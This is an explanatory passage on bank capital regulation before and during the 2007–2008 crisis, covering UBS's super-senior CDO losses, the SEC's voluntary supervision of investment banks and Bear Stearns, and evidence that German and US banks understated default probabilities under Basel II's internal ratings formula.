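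Hedges then removed even this small risk from the internal reports. UBS insured some positions with specialist bond insurers. For others it used what it called AMPS trades, which covered only initial losses of up to 2% to 4% of the position, or $20 million to $40 million on $1 billion. UBS had concluded from past price movements that this was enough, and treated the positions as fully hedged. Senior managers received figures net of hedges, so a position with 2% protection could be left out of the totals as if it were fully insured. Risk managers classed the super seniors as "VaR neutral" and left them out of key reports. Most business lines also had no limit on the face value of their holdings. Such a limit would have caught the build-up whatever the model showed.

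Several other checks might have worked, but each came too late or missed the point:

- UBS approved the AMPS hedges one deal at a time, and only after it had already acquired the securities.
- In March 2007 a risk committee turned down a proposal for hard limits on the size of the balance sheet.
- Internal auditors told the same committee that losses could quickly eat through the lower layers of a CDO. It ordered a closer study, which arrived after the crisis had begun.
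- UBS's own analysts published gloomy research on subprime loans made in 2006, though they did not expect AAA securities to suffer.

In May 2007 the business's managers were still planning for growth, which would have required much higher VaR limits. UBS understood the extent of its exposure only in early August. FX Markets' *Carry trades added to UBS subprime woes* reports that the bank had written down $18.7 billion by the end of the year. By mid-2008 the total was $42.8 billion, including $21.7 billion on the super seniors. The super senior writedowns equalled 43% of the $50 billion, more than ten times what the most generous standard AMPS hedge would have covered. UBS conceded in its report that its reliance on VaR had been "inappropriate", according to the trade article *UBS report lists failures in risk management*.

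The commission found that UBS had broken the legal requirement of proper business conduct, but it took no action against the directors and executives then in office. It found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks to earn bonuses, or that risk controllers had seen the danger and ignored it. Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs* notes that UBS's general counsel and internal auditors prepared the bank's account, with help from outside lawyers and accountants. The commission admitted that supervisors had missed the risks too. These findings call for some caution, because the bank and the commission both had reason to prefer an honest mistake to a deliberate gamble as the explanation. But the managers bought more super seniors in the second quarter of 2007, when people who expected a collapse would have been selling.

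### Why banks held so many AAA tranches

Economists disagree about how much of this the capital rules explain. *Manufacturing Tail Risk* (2010), by Viral Acharya, Thomas Cooley, Matthew Richardson and Ingo Walter, argues that large financial institutions built up tail risks (small chances of very large losses) with too little capital, mainly because government guarantees kept their borrowing cheap and the rules had gaps. The paper relies on aggregate figures for 2003 to mid-2007 and on comparisons with earlier American crises. Such evidence can show that the whole system took on more risk, but it cannot easily show why one bank bought heavily and another did not.

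In *Why Did Holdings of Highly Rated Securitization Tranches Differ So Much across Banks?* (2014), Isil Erel, Taylor Nadauld and René Stulz estimated how much of these tranches US bank holding companies held before the crisis. A few large banks held tranches worth more than their core capital, but the typical bank held a trivial amount. The banks most active in securitisation tended to hold more, which suggests that the holdings were partly a by-product of making and selling such securities.

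The risk weight alone cannot easily explain why some banks bought so many AAA tranches, because every US bank could use the 20% weight and most bought very few. UBS fits quite well with the explanation that banks held these tranches as a by-product of their CDO business. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission concluded that, at least late in the boom, the CDO business worked only because UBS, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup were willing to keep the super-senior layers that nobody else wanted. UBS also lent money to its trading desks at the same low rate whatever they bought, which made low-yielding securities look profitable.

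However, a bank can keep unsold tranches only if they are cheap to hold. Suppose a super-senior tranche earns 0.1% a year more than it costs to fund, or $1 million on $1 billion, and that capital costs an extra five percentage points a year, as in the estimate for conduits. At the 20% weight, the bank needs $16 million of capital, which costs $0.8 million a year, so it makes a small profit. At the 50% weight for mortgages, it needs $40 million, which costs $2 million, so it loses money. The low requirement may therefore have made the by-product worth keeping, even if few banks went looking for it.

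In their study of conduits, Acharya and his co-authors point out that another common account, in which banks used securitisation to unload bad assets on ignorant investors, cannot explain why banks kept so much of the risk themselves. They also cite work by Andrea Beltratti and Stulz, who found that bank shares did better in the crisis in countries with stricter capital regulation, though this is only a correlation.

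Capital savings do not explain every purchase. The UBS unit that managed its reserve of easily sold assets held about $30 billion of asset-backed securities by June 2007. Varma recounts in *UBS thought subprime was safer than Japanese Government Bonds* that the unit started buying them in late 2002 or early 2003, after UBS's risk controllers downgraded Japan and it had to cut its Japanese holdings. Japanese government bonds already had a 0% risk weight, so UBS can hardly have switched to save capital. It was trying to reduce its risk, but it lost $1.99 billion.

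## The SEC's voluntary supervision of investment banks, 2004–2008

Unlike UBS, five large US investment banks (Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns) had no regulator responsible for the whole group. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had authority only over their broker-dealers, the subsidiaries that trade securities for customers and for the firm itself. In 2004 it offered to supervise parent companies that volunteered, and to let their broker-dealers calculate capital with internal models. All five had joined this Consolidated Supervised Entities programme by November 2005. Within three years Lehman was bankrupt, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had sold themselves to commercial banks, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve.

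### Why the banks volunteered

A 2002 European Union directive gave the banks a pressing reason to join the SEC's programme. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's 2008 audit of the programme, *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities*, a US securities firm that could not show that a US regulator supervised its whole group risked extra capital charges in Europe or having to put its European businesses under a separate holding company.

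The other attraction was a lower capital requirement. Under the SEC's ordinary net capital rule, a broker-dealer deducted a fixed percentage, called a haircut, from the value of each security it owned, and had to have enough capital left afterwards. A firm holding $10 billion of bonds with a 6% haircut would deduct $600 million. If its own model produced a deduction of $200 million, switching to the model would free $400 million for other business. The banks had wanted a change before the directive existed. In testimony from 2000, quoted by the blog This Modern World, Henry Paulson, then head of Goldman Sachs, told the SEC that global firms had been urging reform for many years.

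In return, the parent companies agreed to report their finances regularly, document their risk controls and let SEC inspectors examine their books. They could leave at any time. The commission approved the arrangement unanimously, according to a news report that Ritholtz (2008) reposted in *SEC*.

### How the programme worked

Each parent company calculated a capital ratio by Basel II's methods, so timing does not rule out Basel II as a cause of these firms' problems, as it does for the US commercial banks. The programme used the Federal Reserve's 10% standard for a well-capitalised bank holding company, and a firm had to notify the SEC if its ratio fell below 10% or seemed likely to. SEC staff say they made firms add fixed haircuts to the charge that their VaR models produced for trading positions, and that the haircuts came to several times the VaR charge. The programme did not limit the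 parent company's leverage, although US banks were subject to a leverage limit.

The SEC designed the liquidity rule itself. An investment bank could not count on loans from the central bank, so each firm had to be able to survive a year without new unsecured borrowing. The rule assumed that a firm could still borrow against good collateral. Under a 2006 agreement with the British regulator, four of the firms had to hold at least $10 billion in cash and easily sold securities, while Bear Stearns, the smallest, had to hold $5 billion.

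About 25 people ran the programme. Around 13 of them monitored the firms, in teams of three per firm, mainly through regular meetings, and seven carried out inspections. The Inspector General found several gaps in this work:

- The SEC approved four of the five firms before its inspectors had finished their initial checks.
- In March 2007 the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, began moving inspections of the parent companies to the Division of Trading and Markets, which ran the programme. Eighteen months later the division had not completed one.
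- The rule required outside auditors to report on each firm's risk controls, but the division let the firms' own internal auditors do it.

### What the Inspector General found at Bear Stearns

In June 2007 two hedge funds managed by Bear Stearns collapsed after losses on subprime mortgages. In the week of 10 March 2008 rumours spread that the firm itself was short of cash, and lenders stopped renewing even loans backed by collateral. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York provided emergency funding on Friday 14 March. By Sunday Bear Stearns had agreed to sell itself to JPMorgan.

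Senator Charles Grassley asked the SEC's Inspector General to examine the agency's supervision of Bear Stearns. The audit, which drew on the work of the finance professor Albert Kyle, found that the bank had met the programme's standards throughout.

| Measure | Programme's standard | Bear Stearns |
|---|---|---|
| Basel capital ratio | 10% | Above 10% from joining until the collapse |
| Liquid assets | $5 billion | $7.6 billion in May 2007, $21 billion in early March 2008 |
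| Total assets divided by equity | None | About 33 |

The SEC blacked out the exact capital ratio in the published audit, but the first and last rows show how much the ratio depended on the risk weights. With assets of 33 times equity, a loss of about 3% of assets would have wiped out the shareholders. If equity had been the firm's only capital, a reported ratio above 10% would have required risk-weighted assets of less than about 30% of total assets. Basel rules count some other funding as capital, so the true share may have been higher.

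SEC staff had noticed many of the risks. Before Bear Stearns joined the program, they knew that its holdings of mortgage securities had been growing for years and had at times exceeded the firm's own limits, but they did not try to restrict these holdings. In 2006 they discussed problems at one of the firm's subsidiaries. Kyle thought these discussions had identified precisely the kinds of risk that became the subprime crisis less than a year later. Yet the staff did not press Bear Stearns to cut its subprime exposure or to add a collapse of the subprime market to its stress tests.

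Bear Stearns's models were weakest in mortgages, its fastest-growing business. Its risk managers knew most about exotic derivatives. Its VaR models left out the risk that investors would demand much higher yields on prime and near-prime mortgages without government-agency backing. The firm had proposed stress tests for this risk in 2005, but Kyle found no evidence that it ran them before 2007. It did not build falling house prices into its mortgage models until late 2007.

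Kyle found that Bear Stearns used VaR more for reporting to regulators than for managing its risks. Its traders seem to have relied on different models from those behind the VaR figures sent to the SEC, so the SEC was checking figures that may have had little influence on what the traders did. In Bear Stearns's case, this undercut the argument of Greenspan and others, who had favoured internal models because banks used them to run their own business.

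Kyle also questioned how much capital Bear Stearns held against its large loan to one of the failing hedge funds, which had pledged mortgage-related assets as collateral. Once the fund was in distress, Bear Stearns bore all the risk of those assets losing more value. He argued that the bank should have held at least as much capital as if it had owned the assets. The staff replied that the collateral was worth more than the loan and that Basel II did not require this treatment. Bear Stearns later took over much of the portfolio and wrote down its value.

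The SEC lost track of other problems. The division recorded them in emails and monthly memos, and sometimes needed detailed research to find out how one had ended. When responsibility for inspections changed hands in 2007, the division assumed that the previous inspection office would follow up on its own findings, but that office thought this was no longer its job. One finding concerned internal audit papers that Bear Stearns had failed to keep. Both offices had agreed to resolve it before the firm joined, but the SEC approved the firm anyway and never verified that it had fixed the problem.

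The Inspector General also found no sign that staff had pressed Bear Stearns to raise capital before March 2008, and the firm raised none in 2007 or 2008. Bond investors saw more risk in the firm than its capital ratio indicated. A ten-year bond that it had recently issued at a yield 3.62 percentage points above US Treasuries was trading at 4.60 points above them by March.

The auditors did not try to establish why Bear Stearns failed, and they did not recalculate its capital or liquidity. Their evidence is much stronger on what the SEC knew and did than on whether firmer supervision would have saved the bank.

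### The SEC's reply

Cox called all 26 of the audit's recommendations well-considered. The Division of Trading and Markets accepted 20 of the 23 addressed to it, but called the audit fundamentally flawed. It complained that the auditors had not interviewed its senior managers, that Kyle had spent only three hours with its staff before writing his part, and that he had relied on informal notes. The Inspector General replied that the auditors had spoken with the division weekly and sometimes daily, including with senior officials, and that the division had left two sets of questions unanswered.

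Some of the division's corrections were sound. Kyle had observed that Bear Stearns priced securities more from recent trades than from models. The division took this as a criticism and pointed out that accounting standards give priority to recent trades where they exist. It also said the firm had responded to concerns about its models by hiring staff and reviewing its mortgage models between September 2006 and December 2007.

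The division's main defence was that it had applied the international standard conservatively and added a liquidity rule, but that the crisis was too severe even for these stricter requirements. This is a fair answer to the charge that the SEC let the firm operate below accepted standards. It is a weaker answer on mortgages, because Basel II's second pillar left supervisors to deal with risks that the minimum capital ratio missed.

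The division also insisted that 10% was a reporting threshold rather than a capital requirement, and that it had always had broad authority to make a firm raise capital or shrink. If so, its inaction is harder to explain. By contrast, a news story reposted as *Shrinking capital ratios and growing* (2008) says the SEC could not force Bear Stearns to raise capital because the programme was voluntary. In either case, the SEC seems to have treated a ratio above 10% as sufficient.

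### Did the 2004 rule raise a leverage limit from 12 to 30?

Many accounts of the crisis hold that the rule let investment banks more than double their borrowing. This Modern World relays a New York Times report that it allowed leverage to rise from 12:1 to as much as 40:1. Hambrecht (2011), in a paper on the Volcker rule, says leverage rose from 12 or 13 times equity to 30 times, and dates the increase to 2002. The claim gained authority from Lee Pickard, a former director of the SEC division that later ran the programme. The New York Sun's *Ex-SEC Official Blames Agency for Blow-Up* reports his view that the rule change led to the failure of Lehman, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch.

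SEC staff rebutted Pickard in their reply to the Inspector General. The old net capital rule had let broker-dealers choose between two methods. The first capped a firm's debts at 15 times its net capital, and the staff traced the supposed limit of 12 to this method. The second, in the rule since 1975, required net capital of at least 2% of certain sums, mainly what customers owed the firm. The broker-dealers in the programme had used the second method, which restrained leverage through haircuts and set no explicit ratio. The 2004 rule therefore could not have lifted a 12-to-1 limit for them.

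The claim also compares two different things, because the net capital rule applied to the broker-dealer, while the figure of 30 or more is the whole group's total assets divided by its equity. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted in a 2009 report on leverage that the SEC used the net capital rule to limit leverage at broker-dealers, but required certain parent companies to report risk-based capital ratios and meet liquidity requirements. Before 2004 the SEC had no authority to cap the parents' leverage. Hambrecht concedes that the existing rules allowed almost unlimited leverage. The Inspector General's figures for the five groups begin in August 2006, so they show that leverage was high but cannot show whether the rule raised it.

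A more modest criticism still stands. In Senate testimony, the law professor John Coffee (2009) objected that the programme let the banks determine their own capital adequacy with models they had designed, and that the SEC deferred to those models. "Deferred" is slightly too strong, given the extra haircuts that the SEC staff describe. But if haircuts had restrained broker-dealers' leverage, as the staff argued, then replacing them with a lower modelled charge loosened that restraint. The size of the effect would depend on each firm's models and positions, and nothing in the rule implies a jump in leverage from 12 to 30.

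### The end of the programme

Cox closed the programme on 26 September 2008. He concluded in the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008) that "voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that the programme had seemed to lack a mandate and had been less effective because the firms could withdraw at will. His staff had told the auditors that the firms' right to leave created tension whenever the SEC wanted to impose tougher requirements. This may help explain why the SEC put so little pressure on Bear Stearns.

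But Bear Stearns was already meeting the programme's capital requirement, so it did not need to withdraw to avoid it. A firm that withdrew would also have faced the problem with the European directive again, unless it found another supervisor. And compulsory supervision had not protected other lenders, such as IndyMac, a savings bank that failed in July 2008. Three days earlier, Cox had told the Senate, in testimony the SEC published, that the programme had borrowed its capital and liquidity measures from commercial banking, with similarly unfortunate results. A compulsory programme using the same measures would still have classed Bear Stearns as well capitalised.

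Cox and his staff blamed the collapse on a loss of funding rather than a lack of capital. Lenders had refused to make even short-term loans backed by government-agency securities worth more than the loans. Erik Sirri, the director of the division, told the Senate in March 2009 that "no parent company liquidity pool can withstand a 'run on the bank'", as ThinkAdvisor's *SEC* (2009) reports. Supervisors had not thought such a run possible at a well-capitalised firm with high-quality assets. But Bear Stearns itself had begun arranging committed secured loans in November 2006, and its 60-day stress test, unlike the SEC's one-year test, did not assume that secured funding would always be available.

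The run explains the speed of the collapse better than the capital figures do, since $21 billion of liquid assets was not enough to last more than days. But capital may still have been too low. By the division's own account, secured lenders pulled back because they feared further losses at Bear Stearns. More equity might have reassured them, as the Inspector General suggested, though nobody can say how much would have been enough.

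Kyle added that firms have less need for committed private credit lines if they can rely on the central bank to lend against their collateral. Bear Stearns could not borrow directly from the Federal Reserve, so its emergency loan had to pass through JPMorgan. On 21 September, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley won approval to become bank holding companies. This put them under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, which, unlike the SEC, could lend to firms in distress.

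## Basel II's credit-risk formula and what German banks did with it

The internal models at UBS and Bear Stearns estimated losses on trading positions. Estimates of losses on ordinary loans are harder to check, because a bank may hold the loans for years and they often have no market price. From 2007, under Basel II, a German bank with an approved model could lower the capital it needed for a company loan by estimating a lower chance that the company would default. Germany's central bank collected these estimates, so economists could compare them with other banks' estimates for the same company and with actual defaults. The estimates were lower where they determined capital, but it is harder to say why.

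### The formula

The regulator's formula in the internal ratings-based approach (IRB) has four inputs:

- Probability of default (PD) is the estimated chance that the borrower defaults within one year.
- Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the loan that the bank expects to lose if the borrower defaults.
- Exposure at default is the amount the borrower would owe at that point, including credit lines it would probably have drawn by then.
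- Maturity (M) is the remaining life of the loan in years.

In the foundation version of IRB, the bank estimates only the PD and uses standard values for the rest, such as an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years. In the advanced version it estimates all four.

For company loans, the formula gives the required capital, K, as a share of the exposure.

| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Capital requirement | K = LGD × [N(x) − PD] × A |
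| Stressed default threshold | x = [G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)] / √(1 − R) |
| Correlation | R = 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD) |
| Maturity adjustment | A = [1 + (M − 2.5) × b] / (1 − 1.5 × b), where b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)² |

N is the standard normal distribution function, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. G does the reverse. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains the reasoning behind the formula, which is easiest to follow using the example of a company with a PD of 1%.

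The formula is based on a model by the economist Robert Merton, in which a company defaults when its assets are worth less than it owes. If changes in asset values follow a normal distribution, a PD of 1% means the company defaults when the change in its asset value is at least 2.33 standard deviations below average. In the formula, G(PD) is this threshold.

Companies also tend to do badly at the same time, because they depend on the same economy. R is the assumed correlation between the asset values of any two borrowers. It falls from 24% for the safest companies towards 12% for the riskiest, on the view that a weak company is more likely to fail for reasons of its own. In a portfolio of many small loans, borrowers' individual luck tends to average out, so only a bad economy can produce a disastrous year.

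G(0.999) represents a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. In such a year, the formula raises the default rate from 1% to 14%. With an LGD of 45%, the bank loses 6.3% of what it has lent. It should already have covered the average loss of 0.45% through interest income and provisions (money set aside for bad loans), so the formula subtracts it, leaving 5.9%.

The maturity adjustment allows for the chance that a borrower weakens without defaulting, which makes a long loan less valuable. It equals 1 for a one-year loan. At a PD of 1%, it rises to 1.26 for a 2.5-year loan and 1.69 for a five-year loan.

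Suppose a bank lends €100 million for 2.5 years with a loss given default (LGD) of 45%, and its estimate of the borrower's probability of default (PD) falls from 1% to 0.5%.

| Step | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Default rate in the thousand-year recession | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in that year | 6.3% | 4.4% |
| Loss after subtracting the average loss | 5.9% | 4.2% |
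| Maturity adjustment | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Capital required | €7.4 million | €5.6 million |
| Equivalent risk weight | 92% | 70% |

The last row is K multiplied by 12.5, and it matches Basel II's table of *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019). The example leaves out a scaling factor, which the Basel Committee kept the option of applying to the total. Under the standardised approach, a company without an external credit rating had a risk weight of 100%, so IRB reduced the requirement for any such company with a PD below about 1.3%.

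The formula treats each loan separately, whatever else the bank owns. A bank that lends only to shipping companies needs the same capital for a given loan as a bank with borrowers in every industry. The Committee chose this because a formula that depended on the whole portfolio would have been too complex for most banks and supervisors. It calibrated the weights to well-diversified banks and left supervisors to deal with concentrated banks under pillar two.

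### Where a lower estimate pays most

The risk weight rises steeply with the PD at first and then flattens out. The table shows how far a bank must lower its PD estimate to save roughly the same amount of capital on a €100 million loan.

| Change in PD | Change in risk weight | Capital saved |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.10% to 0.05% | From 29.65% to 19.65% | €0.80 million |
| From 1.00% to 0.75% | From 92.32% to 82.78% | €0.76 million |
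| From 5% to 4% | From 149.86% to 139.58% | €0.82 million |

Lowering the estimated probability of default (PD) by 0.05 percentage points for the safest company reduces required capital by as much as lowering it by a full point for the riskiest. The smaller change is also the hardest to detect. Among 1,000 companies, a PD of 0.10% implies one default a year and a PD of 0.05% implies one every two years, so a supervisor would need many years of data to tell which was right. The EU's version of the rules, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/48/EC* (2006), set a minimum PD of 0.03% for companies, but the risk weight at that PD is only 14%.

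The ranking changes if a bank understates all its PDs by the same proportion. Halving a PD of 0.10% saves €0.8 million, while halving a PD of 10% saves about €3.5 million. So whether a bank gains more by understating PDs on safe or risky loans depends on whether supervisors are more likely to notice a change in percentage points or in proportion.

Banks using the advanced approach can also reduce their required capital by lowering their estimates of loss given default (LGD). Required capital is proportional to LGD, so halving LGD halves the requirement, whereas halving the probability of default from 1% to 0.5% reduces it by only a quarter.

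### The German rollout as a test

Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks that Behn and colleagues studied applied to use IRB, but those 45 made about half of the loans in the sample. Each gave the supervisor a plan that divided its loans into portfolios and set dates for switching them, normally within five years. A portfolio could switch only once the bank had used the model internally for at least three years and the supervisor was satisfied with it. Supervisors could not examine all the models at once, which caused further delays. After the switch, the bank could not move the portfolio back or take individual loans out of it.

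For several years, PDs determined a bank's capital requirement for some of its loans but not for others. Loans not yet moved to the model-based approach stayed under the standardised approach, but the bank still had to report PDs for them as part of getting its models approved. The researchers could therefore compare these loans with the model-based ones.

The data come from the central bank's credit register for 2008 to 2012, which covers exposures of at least €1.5 million. The averages below are based on yearly observations of loans at the 45 banks, 59,000 for loans still under the standardised approach and 237,985 for loans under IRB.

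| Average | Standardised approach | IRB |
|---|---|---|
| PD reported by the bank | 2.62% | 1.76% |
| Loans that defaulted within a year | 2.17% | 2.59% |
| Risk weight by the IRB formula | 59.0% | 49.0% |
| Loss first recorded | 0.49% | 0.51% |
| Interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

Banks slightly overestimated default risk on standardised loans, whose PDs did not affect capital, and greatly underestimated it on IRB loans. In all five years, the average PD on IRB loans was below the share that defaulted. This gap persisted when the economy recovered, and standardised loans showed no similar gap during the same recession, so the recession alone probably does not explain it. Initial losses were about the same in both groups, but losses on IRB loans were 0.64 to 0.78 percentage points higher once Behn and colleagues included the corrections that banks later made to whole portfolios.

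### Two banks, one company

These averages might still reflect differences between borrowers, so the main test compares banks' estimates for the same company in the same year. One bank has already moved its loan to IRB, while the other still has its loan under the standardised approach. Both are estimating the probability of the same event, because German loan contracts generally treat a default on one loan as a default on all of them. The PD on the IRB loan was 22% to 29% lower. The 22% figure allows for some banks being more optimistic than others in a given year, whatever the rules.

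For a typical company, with the median PD of 0.38%, closing a gap of this size would raise the capital requirement by a moderate 12.5% to 17.5%.

Banks did not switch portfolios in random order, which could distort the comparison. But they had to start with models that had performed well, and the approved models were slightly better at ranking borrowers by risk. Better models should have produced more accurate default probabilities, so this should have narrowed the gap.

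The researchers also compared IRB loans with each other, which avoids the question of timing. Among banks lending to the same company in the same year, a capital ratio one percentage point lower went with a reported PD about 2% lower. Banks that depended more on lending for their income also reported lower PDs. Both patterns are consistent with banks trying to save capital. Larger banks reported slightly higher PDs, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that the banks with the most lawyers and consultants would understate PDs the most. Behn and colleagues suggest that large banks may have had other ways to reduce risk weights, such as lowering their LGD estimates.

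Transitional rules initially limited how far a bank could reduce its capital requirement. According to the Basel II text published by the BIS, an IRB bank's requirement could not fall below 90% of the Basel I figure in 2008 or 80% in 2009. A bank already at that limit would not have benefited immediately from a lower PD, though it could expect to benefit later.

### The €34.7 billion gap

Behn and colleagues then estimated how much more capital the banks would have needed if their PDs had matched actual default rates. They sorted the IRB loans by reported PD into four groups with equal numbers of loans and looked at the part of each loan not backed by collateral.

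| Reported PD | Capital per €100 at reported PDs | Capital per €100 at actual default rates | Extra capital (billions of euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.12% | 1.9 | 6.1 | 24.4 |
| 0.12% to 0.39% | 3.9 | 7.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.39% to 1.14% | 6.7 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| Over 1.14% | 13.5 | 14.3 | 1.2 |

The total requirement would have risen 76%, from €45.6 billion to €80.3 billion. Most of the increase comes from the loans that looked safest. Their average PD was 0.06%, but 0.53% of them defaulted within a year. A default rate of 0.06% corresponds to a Moody's rating of Aa3, and 0.53% corresponds to Ba1, which is below investment grade.

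The €34.7 billion is a rough measure of how far capital fell short, and shading explains only part of it. In the comparison of two banks lending to the same company, PDs on IRB loans were about 30% lower for the safer half of companies and 12% lower for the riskier half. Correcting a PD of 0.06% for a 30% understatement gives about 0.09%, still far below 0.53%.

Sorting the loans by reported PD probably explains part of the rest. Even an unbiased model will sometimes give a company too low a PD by chance, and such companies end up in the lowest group, where their defaults make the estimates look worse. A PD is also supposed to reflect normal conditions, and these data include a deep recession. But random errors should cancel out over the whole sample, and the average PD on IRB loans was still too low by about a third.

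### New loans and old loans

Behn and colleagues found no significant change in the PDs that banks assigned to existing customers after those customers' loans moved to IRB. They compared PDs within each lending relationship, using 7,685 observations of customers whose loans moved during the period and whose PDs the bank then reassessed. A sudden fall in PDs across a newly approved portfolio would have been an obvious warning sign for the supervisor.

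PDs understated defaults more for loans made after the reform. The researchers compared IRB loans from 2007, the first year of Basel II in Germany, with IRB loans from 2006. In 2009 the PDs on the 2007 loans fell short of actual defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than those on the 2006 loans. In 2010 the difference was about 1 point. Loans under the standardised approach showed no significant difference between the two years, which suggests that the IRB result was not due to banks lending carelessly to everyone in 2007, at the end of the boom.

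A bank needed permission to change an approved model, but it still had some control over the model's inputs. The estimate of a company's probability of default (PD) may depend on a loan officer's opinion of its managers or competitive position, as well as on its accounts. An officer who leaves out a bad impression lowers the PD without changing the model, and a supervisor is unlikely to notice when there is no earlier estimate for comparison.

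The reform also led the 45 banks to increase their lending by about 9% relative to banks that stayed with the standardised approach, and to favour companies with low PDs. Supporters of risk-based capital had wanted this shift towards safer borrowers, but the PDs of the apparently safest companies were also the least reliable. Behn and colleagues do not try to weigh the benefit of more lending against the harm of thinner capital.

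### What the interest rates suggest

Despite their low PDs, the IRB loans carried higher interest rates on average. When the researchers compared loans to the same company in the same year, the gap was between 1 and 2 percentage points. A bank that believed its PDs should not have charged more for these loans. The researchers conclude that the banks knew about the risk and left it out of the figures they reported. Supervisors could not have compared the rates themselves because they did not see the interest rates on individual loans.

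This is the most direct evidence on what the banks believed, but also the thinnest. The credit register does not record interest rates, so the researchers inferred them from repayment patterns and companies' total interest payments. The same-company comparison has only 1,677 observations, against 50,798 for PDs. A higher rate can also have other causes. If a default on one loan is a default on all, both lenders face the same chance of default, and the one charging more may expect to recover less or may have more bargaining power. The researchers allowed for collateral, loan size and whether the bank was the company's main lender, but other loan terms also affect the rate.

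### American loan syndicates

Large companies often take out a single loan from a group of banks, called a syndicate. In the United States, regulators collect the PD that each large bank in the syndicate reports. This comparison is cleaner than the German one because the banks are judging the same loan as well as the same borrower. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk.

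The 2014 working paper by Plosser and Santos covers 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013 and measures how far each bank's probability of default (PD) was from the median for the syndicate. On average, the most optimistic bank reported PDs 25% below the median and the most cautious reported PDs 69% above it. Only three of the 15 banks were below the median on average.

A capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with a PD about 0.07 percentage points lower. A difference of one standard deviation in the banks' capital ratios, 2.4 points, therefore corresponds to a difference in PD of about 0.17 points. For a loan with the median PD of 0.7%, a reduction of that size would lower the capital requirement by roughly a tenth. Between banks with low and high capital, the average PD across the loan portfolio could differ by as much as one percentage point, which the researchers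 estimated would change risk-weighted assets by about a third.

Plosser and Santos followed each bank over time and found that when its capital ratio fell, its PDs also tended to fall relative to those of its peers. This cannot be explained by a fixed attitude to risk, with banks that have little capital sincerely seeing less risk in their borrowers. It also does not seem that these banks merely chose the loans they liked best, because the link was stronger for banks that had arranged the loan themselves, which have other reasons to take part, such as fees and their relationship with the borrower.

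The link was also stronger for large loans and for private companies, whose risk is harder to check against public information. The German study similarly found a smaller gap for companies with an external credit rating, although these made up only 0.1% of its sample. At banks with less capital, the reported PDs also explained less of the variation in interest margins. This suggests that the PDs left out information the banks used to set prices, but only eight banks had made enough loans for the test.

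The two studies differ on where banks understate probabilities of default (PDs) most. The German study found the most understatement on the safest loans, while the American study found that understatement was most strongly linked to bank capital on the riskiest. Both teams say the curve of risk weights explains their result. Behn and colleagues reason that a small cut in PD saves the most capital when the PD is low, and Plosser and Santos reason that a bank needs a larger cut to save the same amount when the PD is high. Since the curve can explain either pattern, neither is strong evidence of a motive. The results conflict partly because the American study measures understatement in percentage points, while the main German comparison measures it proportionally. A bank that lowers every PD by a fifth takes 0.02 percentage points off a PD of 0.1% and 1 point off a PD of 5%.

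Plosser and Santos compared the American banks only with each other and not with actual defaults, so the banks with more capital may have been too cautious. Some of the banks were also still in their parallel runs, when PDs did not yet affect their capital. If these banks were already setting PDs too low, German banks may have done the same with loans awaiting approval, and the German comparison would then understate the effect of the rules.

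### Disagreement without bias

Plosser and Santos cite studies from 2002 and 2006 that found different banks giving the same borrower different ratings, before Basel II tied capital requirements to those ratings. So a later finding that one bank's PD for a borrower is twice another's is not, on its own, evidence of manipulation.

A bank's capital requirement will be too low if its estimates are consistently low. But if the bank is too optimistic about some companies and too pessimistic about others, the errors largely cancel out over thousands of loans. Much of the disagreement between banks appears to be of this harmless kind. In the American data, the bank and quarter in which an estimate was made explain only about 5% of the variation in how far PDs differ from the median, measured in percentage points. For LGDs, they explain about 21%.

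Simon Firestone and Marcelo Rezende, who also studied syndicated loans, found systematic differences between banks in LGD. These may have innocent causes. A bank that is good at recovering bad debts will lose less when a borrower defaults, so two banks can be right about different LGDs for the same loan, which is not true of PDs. Plosser and Santos found no link between a bank's LGDs and its capital ratio. LGD, the input on which banks differed most consistently, was therefore not the one that followed their need for capital, even though the formula rewards a lower LGD more than a lower PD. One possible reason is that a large cut in LGD is easier to notice. To lower the expected loss by two thirds, a bank could reduce its PD from 1.5% to 0.5%, or its LGD from 36% to 12%.

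In 2017, Tobias Berg and Philipp Koziol published another study of how consistent banks' ratings are. Behn and colleagues see it as confirming their own findings in a different setting. But a study of consistency mainly shows how widely estimates vary, and showing that capital rules caused the variation requires further evidence.

Differences in average risk weights between whole banks are even weaker evidence. Supervisors who compared banks attributed much of the variation to differences in the banks' assets, and a risk-based rule should give lower weights to a bank with safer loans. Asset mix cannot explain why two banks give the same company different PDs, but it is a good reason not to treat a low average risk weight as a sign of gaming.

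### Shading, choice of model or honest error

A bank may report a low PD for several reasons. Someone there may know the estimate is too low and report it anyway. The bank may have several defensible models and choose the one that requires the least capital, without anyone believing that any figure is false. Or the bank may have made an honest mistake. Behn and colleagues say they are not alleging fraud. Neither they nor Plosser and Santos had internal documents like those investigators used at UBS, so they had to infer motives from patterns in the numbers.

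The data are hard to explain as simple honest error. A mistaken forecast of the German economy should have affected loans under both approaches, and random mistakes should not depend on how much capital the bank has.

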